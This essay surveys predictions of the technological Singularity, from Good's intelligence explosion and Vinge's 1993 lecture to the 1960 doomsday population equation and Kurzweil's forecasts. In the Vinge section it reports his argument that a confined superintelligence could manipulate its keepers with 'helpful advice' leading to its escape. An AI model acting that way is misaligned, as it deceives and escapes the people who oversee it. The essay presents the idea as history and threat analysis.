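# Competing predictions of the technological Singularity: doom, ascension and fusion with AI

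## What the word Singularity has meant

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and human-led history ends. People who use the word disagree about what happens then, and some doubt that anyone could know in advance. The idea developed between the 1950s and the 1990s, first among mathematicians and then among science-fiction writers.

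The word Singularity now refers to several different outcomes. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expects people to merge with their machines and benefit enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Andrey Mir, a Toronto writer in media ecology (the study of media as environments that affect people regardless of content), expects media to absorb their users until AI merges with humans or replaces them.

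### A term from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The function 1/x, for example, equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. Physicists use the word for a similar breakdown in a theory. The equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, give infinite density at the centre of a black hole and yield no predictions there. Most physicists take that infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The centre lies inside the event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape from within, so nobody outside can see what happens inside it.

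The technological use of the word took a different idea from each image: a quantity that runs to infinity and a boundary that blocks the view. A growth curve can have a singularity of the first sort if the growth is hyperbolic, meaning so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Something that doubles every year is huge after a thousand years but still finite.

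The word "singularity" entered discussion of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did much to found game theory and the theory of computing. Von Neumann died in February 1957. A year later, in the memoir *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

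That is a single sentence in a 49-page memoir, and later writers have relied on it heavily. Ulam paraphrased the remark and left it unclear which of the two men chose the phrase "essential singularity". Just before it, he quoted von Neumann directly on a different worry, that humanity might lose interest in science and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The passage doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last working years on automata and the nervous system. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which both mathematicians would have known. Near such a point, a function of a complex number comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. That meaning would suit a history that becomes erratic better than one that merely speeds up, but a single adjective is weak evidence that either man intended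 it.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Von Neumann's remark gave no cause. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, proposed one. As early as 1959, he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought people would then no longer need to work, but that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. The important thing, in his view, was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

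The version that everyone quotes is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

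Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations drop this condition. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and his paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

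Writers today usually call what Good had in mind superintelligence, an AI better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Some use a much stricter definition. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, Chalmers (2010) reserves the word for an AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

David Chalmers also spelled out reasoning that Good passed over quickly. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is then better than people at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor. If each machine does what it is capable of doing, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers allowed for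 "defeaters" that might stop them, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision to ban the research. He also noted that the argument takes for granted that intelligence is a real property, one by which people can rank different systems. Someone who thinks "intelligence" is a loose label for many unrelated skills can reject the argument at its first step.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his four steps don't show it, because each machine could improve on the last while the total gain stayed limited. If the first machine beats its makers by ten points on some scale, the second adds five, the third two and a half, and so on, the total gain never passes twenty. The argument also needs a premise about how large each improvement is compared with the one before.

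Some versions of the idea do involve infinite growth. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles for every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but it is physically impossible because no computer can draw on infinite energy. Chalmers replied that the process might still continue until it reached physical limits, and that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. Machines might also get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. Chalmers took Good's intelligence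 explosion, with or without infinite growth, as the core meaning of "singularity".

### Vinge's lecture and the event horizon

Good spoke of an explosion. The name Singularity came from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* traces the word in this sense to a piece Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge compared the coming change with "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and said the world would pass far beyond human understanding. He also complained, as a science fiction writer, that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible to readers.

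Ten years later Vinge made the case at length, in a lecture at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to an intelligence greater than the human:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that one could fairly call the users superhuman;
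- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge used the name Intelligence Amplification for work on computer networks and on links between people and machines. He suspected that it was a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge predicted from that trend that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

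Vinge argued from evolution that the change would be abrupt. Animals adapt to a new problem only about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments much faster still would be roughly as far ahead of people as people are of other animals. Vinge did not think governments could prevent the change, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Vinge also thought that locking the machine up would fail, and asked the audience to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

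Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about the kind of machine Good had described. He thought it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The human era might end in physical extinction or, more frightening to Vinge, with human-level minds surviving as parts of larger machines. The best outcome he saw was for humans themselves to become the beings that succeeded humanity.

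All of this is hard to reconcile with the best-known part of the lecture, where Vinge called the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". This is the event horizon claim, that people cannot foresee what happens once minds greater than theirs exist. Vinge admitted to having "only analogies" for what the world would look like a month or two after the event. If the claim holds, predictions about life after the Singularity are hard to test. Yet Vinge went on to describe that life in some detail, with selves that people could copy and merge and communication far faster than speech, so in practice the claim served as a warning about how much confidence to place in such predictions.

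Vinge's lecture also described a world in which the Singularity does not come. If single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believed, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Civilisation would have very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up. Vinge thought this might look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

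Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress that becomes too fast to follow. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was the creation of something smarter than people, and acceleration alone would produce only a glut of riches.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By the 2000s the word covered so much that people who argued about it were often arguing about different things. Maisonneuve's 2010 report *The Intelligent Universe* describes Yudkowsky in the audience at futurist meetings, asking Kurzweil whether the Singularity was good or bad and what anyone could do about it, and Kurzweil having no answer. Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil was using the word for the idea that progress would continue as it had for a century. In a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in September 2007, Yudkowsky divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools of thought,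 each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The accelerating change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that people intuitively expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives. It argues that the recent past is a poor guide because technological advances speed up later ones. The strong form of this view is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

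Yudkowsky associated the event horizon school with Vinge. The school holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that a technology that improves on those brains will bring a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong form adds that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play at its level to know where it would move. The school infers from this that the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable.

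The intelligence explosion school is Good's, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. It holds that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The loop does not require AI. People made smarter by brain–computer interfaces, which link the brain's signals to a computer, would probably design better interfaces. In the strong form of this view, the loop grows like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size.

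That last condition is the premise missing from Good's argument. If each improvement leads to half of another, the total, including the first, is two (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and then the process dies out. If each leads to nine-tenths of another, the total is ten. If each leads to one or more, only physical limits restrict the total. Yudkowsky stated the condition in the essay but didn't show that real AI research would meet it.

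The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong ones tend to conflict. Suppose someone forecasts 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event horizon claim is right, the forecast is worthless, because we can't predict what smarter minds will do. If the strong explosion claim is right, the forecast is also far too slow, because designers that think at the speed of transistors will improve chips faster than human engineers did. The event horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, though the essay doesn't work through that case. Anyone who predicts that intelligence will surge until it nears the physical limits is predicting what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives, which the strong event horizon claim rules out.

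The event horizon is the easiest of the three strong claims to weaken. A spectator who could not have guessed one of Deep Blue's moves could still have reasonably predicted that it would beat an amateur. People can roughly predict an outcome without knowing the steps to it if they know what the player is trying to do. Anyone who forecasts paradise or extinction after the Singularity needs some exception of this kind to the event horizon claim.

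### The end of history

Vinge's *Omni* piece was already about human history reaching its singularity, and the phrase "end of history" is still associated with the subject. It means that events would go on, perhaps faster than ever, but human decisions would no longer be the main thing that shapes them. That could happen with everyone dead, with everyone alive and comfortable, or with people so altered that "human" is no longer the obvious word for them. In *The digital age’s reversion to pre-literate communication*, Mir uses "singularity" for a "final reversal" in which the user, the medium and the environment merge into one. This would either alter people to that degree or replace them. Mir's definition belongs to none of Yudkowsky's schools.

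In *Have we reached the end of history?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (1989) gave the same phrase a different meaning. He suggested that humanity's long argument about how to govern itself might be over, with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. In that account people have settled how to rule themselves, whereas after a Singularity people may no longer rule.

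## The equation that set a date of 13 November 2026

Two years after Ulam's memoir appeared, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois put a date on a singularity in human population. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and it ran to infinity late in 2026. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a five-page paper in the journal *Science*, gave the day as Friday 13 November. The population growth they described feeds on itself in much the same way as Good's intelligence explosion.

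### From exponential to hyperbolic growth

The simplest population model assumes that births and deaths per head stay constant. The population N then grows in proportion to its size, dN/dt = rN, which gives exponential growth, N = N₀e^(rt). Ecologists usually add crowding, so that the growth rate falls as N rises and the population levels off. This model works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, but it worked badly for people. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how twentieth-century forecasters predicted a series of ceilings for the human population, which passed them all.

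Von Foerster and his colleagues reversed the effect of numbers. Flies compete with one another, but people can communicate and so can form what the paper calls coalitions against nature. More people might then mean better living conditions and faster growth per head. They made the growth rate per head equal to aN^(1/k), where a and k are constants to fit from data. Multiplying by N gives

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

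and the formula for N follows in four steps:

1. Collect the terms in N on one side: N^(−1−1/k) dN = a dt.
2. Integrate both sides: −kN^(−1/k) = at + constant.
3. Let t₀ be the time at which N^(−1/k) reaches zero. The constant must then be −at₀, so kN^(−1/k) = a(t₀ − t).
4. Solve for N: N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k.

As t approaches t₀, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The exponential formula has no such date. Three billion people in 1960, growing at a steady 2% a year, would have become about 11 billion by November 2026. (Kurzweil's forecasts use exponential curves, so they have no such date either.)

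A population growing at a steady 2% a year doubles every 35 years. In the hyperbolic case with k = 1, each doubling takes half the time remaining before t₀. With 60 years left, the next doubling takes 30 years, the one after that 15, then 7½, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 60 years. Solomonoff's speed explosion follows the same arithmetic.

### Fitting the curve

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to be copies of others. A least-squares fit, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave

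- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

Since k is so close to 1, the population in any year is about 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%, which is small given how rough the early estimates are.

The authors also estimated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the prediction looked easier still, because the curve had to extend only 4% beyond the last observation. That figure is misleading because it measures the gap in calendar years, counted from the birth of Christ. The formula put infinitely many doublings in that last 4%, so nearly all the growth in the forecast lay outside the data.

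For 1960, the formula raises the 66.87 years left to the power 0.990, which gives 64.1, and divides 179 billion by that number. The table repeats the calculation for three later years and compares each result with the United Nations' current population estimate for that year.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate the formula implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
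| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% a year |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% a year |

For more than thirty years, world population was ahead of the equation's prediction. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still slightly ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The predicted figure overtook it within about a year, and the gap then widened quickly. Dahl (2005), in *Population Equation*, put world population at about 6.5 billion, when the formula gave 8.4 billion.

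Growth rates show the failure much earlier. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell to about 1.3% in 2000, whereas the formula predicted that it would keep rising. The population still stayed near the formula's curve for about two decades after the rate began to fall, so anyone who checked only the totals in 1987 would have thought the formula was working well.

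### How seriously the authors meant it

The exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday. A value of 2026.87 covers roughly 12 to 16 November, and he was born on 13 November 1911, as Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* notes. The population biologist Joel Cohen made the same point to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and added that the fit has a margin of five and a half years on either side.

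Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite either. TIME magazine reported in 1960 that he was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem, that accelerating population growth must end in trouble however good food technology becomes. The paper's prediction that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve was also meant to get attention. On its last page, the paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and says this would mean reducing the average family to just over two children. It mentions higher taxes on larger families as one possible method.

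Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, takes the irony further. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he argues that the paper's larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves. The call for population control is plain in von Foerster's text, but this general lesson is harder to find, since the text also includes the claim that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Rocha's interpretation depends more on his knowledge of von Foerster.

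The demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his profession had taken the whole paper as a joke and that the theory could not survive scrutiny. The authors replied that Coale might ask a physicist for help with the equations.

### Why growth slowed

According to *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, political violence, poverty, hunger and infectious disease seem not to have slowed global population growth at all, and only a widening decline in fertility has begun to do so. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn’t allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

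*End of the world in 2026?*, an online tutorial that lets readers adjust the formula's constants, gives a different explanation for the formula's failure, which is that it puts no limit on resources. Such a limit must exist, and by the middle of 2025 the formula had the population doubling in less time than a pregnancy takes. But a shortage of resources doesn't seem to have stopped the growth, because the countries now worrying about low birth rates include South Korea, Japan and much of Western Europe, which have plenty of food. The 1960 paper was broadly right about feeding people.

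The average family worldwide is now close to the size the authors wanted, without a global peoplo-stat, though China did limit births by law. It may even be smaller. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis suggesting that humanity is now probably having too few children to replace itself.

### Yakovenko's refit

The physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the curve in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using far more data, from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time instead of N. If growth is hyperbolic with k = 1, that graph is a straight line that falls to zero at t₀, so both the pattern and any departure from it are easy to see.

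Yakovenko found the straight line, but only from about 1700 to 2000. Extended, it reaches zero in 2030, close to the 1960 result. Growth was roughly exponential before 3000 BCE, then accelerated gently until 1700, on a curve that would not have reached infinity until about 3130. A forecast of doomsday made from that curve in Elizabeth I's time would have been off by about 1,100 years, not 110. The two millennia that seemed in 1960 to follow one law were a period of slow acceleration followed by a period of fast acceleration. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population between 1700 and 2000. The match is good, but both grew rapidly with industry, so they would tend to rise together in any case.

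After 2000 the data bend away from the line. Yakovenko replaced the singularity with a peak:

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

Here C is 263 billion, t₀ is 2030, and τ is 32 years, a cut-off that keeps the denominator above zero. Far from 2030, the formula gives almost the same values as the hyperbola. It gives a maximum population of 8.23 billion in 2030, falling to 5.8 billion by 2062. He suggests that hyperbolic growth ended because its timescale had shrunk to about the length of a human life and could shrink no further.

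Yakovenko's description of past population growth is much stronger than the forecast. The new curve is symmetrical, so the population falls as fast as it rose, but nothing in the data up to 2023 shows that this will happen. The UN's central projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's curve also implies growth of about 0.65% in 2023, when the real figure was nearer 0.9%. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the current population as about 8.3 billion, which is already above the curve's predicted maximum. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, so this doesn't quite settle whether the forecast is right, but a few more years of data should.

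### Could AI restart the curve?

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander connected the population curve to the technological Singularity. He read the 1960 model as a loop in which people have ideas, ideas raise production, more production feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. If so, the economy should have accelerated along with the population, and Alexander argued that it did. The time the world economy took to double had been shrinking for thousands of years, on a trend that pointed to zero in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped shrinking around 1960.

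Alexander's explanation was that the loop broke when families stopped growing with their incomes, so extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. Instead, it produced machines such as tractors, which do the work of many people but can't invent anything. AI could restore the loop, because money would buy computers to run AI researchers, whose discoveries would make more money. He thought this might bring back hyperbolic growth even if the AIs were not much smarter than people, at least until something else ran short.

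Alexander called the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It relies on judging graphs of ancient economies by eye, and nobody measured those economies at the time. The argument also needs more than a working loop, because growth is hyperbolic only if the growth rate keeps rising as the economy gets bigger. If discoveries become harder to make, so that research effort must double just to keep the growth rate steady, an economy full of AI researchers would grow only exponentially, though perhaps very fast. Good's argument lacks a similar premise about the size of successive improvements.

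### The day itself

The date passed with good-humoured coverage. On 4 November 2026, exactly 66 years after the paper appeared, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) told readers not to cancel their plans. The BBC asked the mathematician Sarah Hart to discuss the prediction on Radio 4 the day before the predicted date. Her piece *News just in* (Hart, 2026) remarked that for once the end of the world was not the fault of AI.

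The prediction could be tested before the date arrived, because the paper's formula gave a world population for every year until then, and governments count people. The formula is wrong even allowing for its margin of error, which runs to 2032. With t₀ moved to the end of that range and the other constants unchanged, it still gives about 25 billion people for 2025, three times the real number. The assumption in the paper's subtitle, that the population would go on growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", turned out to be false. There is much less to check in Good's intelligence explosion, since he gave a rough date but no unit for intelligence and no formula for its growth.

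## Ray Kurzweil's prediction that humans will rise by merging with machines

Like von Foerster, Kurzweil forecasts by extending curves, but his curves stay finite, and he expects people to end up far better off. He predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029, that people will start connecting their brains to it in the 2030s, and that by 2045 the combination will be about a million times as intelligent as a person is now.

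Kurzweil set out this prediction in a 2001 essay, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in a sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He writes as an engineer with a long career in AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with dozens of patents for inventions such as early text-recognition software, synthesizers and devices for blind people. His predicted dates have hardly changed in twenty years. The AI critic Gary Marcus once thought Kurzweil had postponed human-level AI to about 2032. Marcus (2024) reported in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil had emailed to say he still predicted 2029.

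### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological change speeds up because people use each generation of a technology to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. He also applied the law to biological evolution and treated technology as a continuation of evolution.

He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That figure seems to count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, with ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The difference hardly matters, because overall progress has no unit of measurement. The law is much easier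 to check for information technologies, whose progress can be measured.

For his main example, computing, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Meanwhile, the hardware changed from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Each type followed an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off as engineers exhausted its possibilities. A new type took over each time, so overall growth remained exponential. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, which covers only integrated circuits, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to continue the trend.

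### Why the curve never reaches infinity

The model behind this has two main quantities. V is computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The clearest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, and it starts from two assumptions:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
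2. Computers help people to learn, so knowledge grows in proportion to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This has the same form as the simplest population model, so knowledge grows exponentially: W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

An exponential has a constant doubling time, but in Kurzweil's data the doubling time was shrinking. So he added the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially as well, N = c₃e^(c₄t). If knowledge grows in proportion to N times V, then

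dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The exponent is still a finite number at every date, so W is finite too. (The formula in the 2001 essay is slightly different and contains a slip. It has the form (C^(at))^(bt), which equals C^(abt²). That beats an exponential, but its growth rate rises only in a straight line.)

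Kurzweil described the Singularity as a period of technological growth so rapid that people without enhancement could not keep up, but with "no discontinuity, no rupture" in the mathematical sense. He also rejected the strong event horizon claim, which holds that we can say nothing meaningful about life after the Singularity. Human brains are limited, he wrote, but they are good enough at abstraction to do so.

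In the appendix, Kurzweil also considers growth laws that reach infinity in finite time. Any equation of the form dW/dt = W^a does this if a is greater than 1, as in von Foerster's population equation. Kurzweil rejects these laws because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far fit a double exponential. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since growth can follow a hyperbola for centuries and then leave it, as population did. Kurzweil also called his first assumption conservative, since innovations tend to multiply one another's effects, which would push the true exponent above 1. The model therefore assumes, rather than proves, that growth never reaches infinity. It also assumes the acceleration, because the equations don't explain why spending on computers should keep growing exponentially.

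Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | What $1,000 buys, on this formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 calculations a second | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

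The doubling time shrinks by a factor of 3.4 each century and never reaches zero. The forecast for 2025 has turned out too high. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $999, does at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about a thirtieth of the forecast, and it reaches that speed only with the least precise arithmetic that AI can use. But the curve is so steep that this shortfall amounts to a delay of four or five years. If the card is measured on ordinary, more precise arithmetic, it is about nine years behind.

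### Why 2045

Nothing in a double exponential marks out one year from the next, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasoning from the book:

1. A human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion people do about 10²⁶.
2. By 2030 the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second, so each year's spending will add at least 10²⁶, as much as all of humanity.
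4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's spending will add 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all of humanity.

Kurzweil judged that machines would have to exceed humanity a billion times, not just match it, for the change to be profound enough. AI Impacts points out that his reason is unclear. The billionfold level might mark the latest date for a great disruption, but one could easily happen in the early 2030s, when machines would first match humanity. The book's formula also does not reach 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 until about 2049. For 2045, it gives about 24 million times humanity's capacity instead of a billion.

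Kurzweil was not worried about errors in his estimate of the brain's complexity. He calculated that if neurons were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, the machines would arrive about nine years later, and that a factor of a billion would delay them by only 24 years. This is right as long as computing power per dollar keeps growing along the curve he projected, and he has continued to believe it will. In an interview in the NZ Herald, he used this trend to explain why he thought the Singularity was only 20 years away.

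### From human-level AI to a millionfold gain

That line is about hardware, and Kurzweil has always said that hardware is not enough. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. Researchers would scan it region by region, work out what each region computes, and build electronic versions. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he predicts that this work will be complete by 2029, the year he also gives for human-level AI.

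Today's AI systems learned mostly from enormous quantities of text, with little help from brain scans. Kurzweil's 2001 essay briefly mentioned this route, predicting that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and journals. This prediction has proved much more accurate than the essay's long passages on brain scanning.

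Kurzweil told Marcus that by human-level AI he means AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He has since raised the standard to expert performance in thousands of fields but kept the same date. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as expecting that people "really won't be convinced in 2026" but might be in 2027 or 2028.

Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s people will connect their brains to AI using nanobots, robots no bigger than a blood cell. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and settle beside neurons, where they would detect or trigger the neurons' firing and communicate by radio with one another and with outside computers. People could inject or even swallow the nanobots, and could direct them to leave. In his later writing, the nanobots connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract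 thought, to computers in the cloud that would work like extra cortex.

Kurzweil got the date for nanobots by extending another trend. He estimated in 2001 that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 per decade in each dimension. At that rate, a device one millimetre across in 2001 would measure about 7 micrometres in 2030, roughly the width of a red blood cell. But a working nanobot also needs a source of power, a way to steer, and a way to sit in a capillary without blocking it, and shrinking the parts doesn't provide these. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain–computer interface that needs no surgery. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that users would snort nanoparticles, which are far from being robots that add cortex.

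The last step in Kurzweil's prediction is a gain in intelligence. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports his usual figure of a millionfold, but in a podcast interview in January 2026 he predicted only a thousandfold gain. Nobody has a scale on which one mind could be a thousand or a million times as intelligent as another, so it is hard to say how the observable results of the two gains would differ.

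If the gain did reach a millionfold, the biological brain would be doing about a millionth of the thinking. Kurzweil accepts this. In his view, biological thinking is at a standstill, and machine thinking will dominate it well before the end of the century. He still calls the result human because the machines derive from human civilisation. His optimism depends heavily on that definition, which would also seem to cover a world with no people left, only machines that had learned everything from them. Kurzweil plainly doesn't want that outcome.

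Kurzweil also said little in 2001 about why the machines would stay friendly. He expected them to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who remained unenhanced, although serving those people would take up only a trivial part of their intelligence. He was less worried about the danger of self-replicating technology because of the example of computer viruses, which do far less damage than computers do good. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but replied that people would respond much more seriously to threats that could. This argument is reasonable for dangers that people can see coming and are clever enough to stop, but it is less reassuring about machines that are much cleverer than people.

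Kurzweil, who is 78, also expects medicine to keep people alive long enough to benefit. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports his forecast that around 2032 people could reach "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. He bases this on AI's ability to search through millions of possible drugs and simulate their effects. He told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that this would not guarantee immortality, since people would still die in accidents. Gefen notes that most of the research is still at the stage of cell studies, animal trials or early human trials, and often targets particular diseases rather than ageing as a whole. It also takes years to find out whether a drug makes people live longer, even if AI proposes it quickly.

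### Whether the merged person is the same person

People alive now would benefit from ascension only if they survived the merger. Kurzweil took this problem seriously but left it unsolved. If a machine scanned his brain in full detail and built an electronic copy, the new Ray would remember growing up in Queens and insist that he is Kurzweil. But the old Ray would still be there, and he would not agree to die just because a copy exists. So the copy seems to be someone else.

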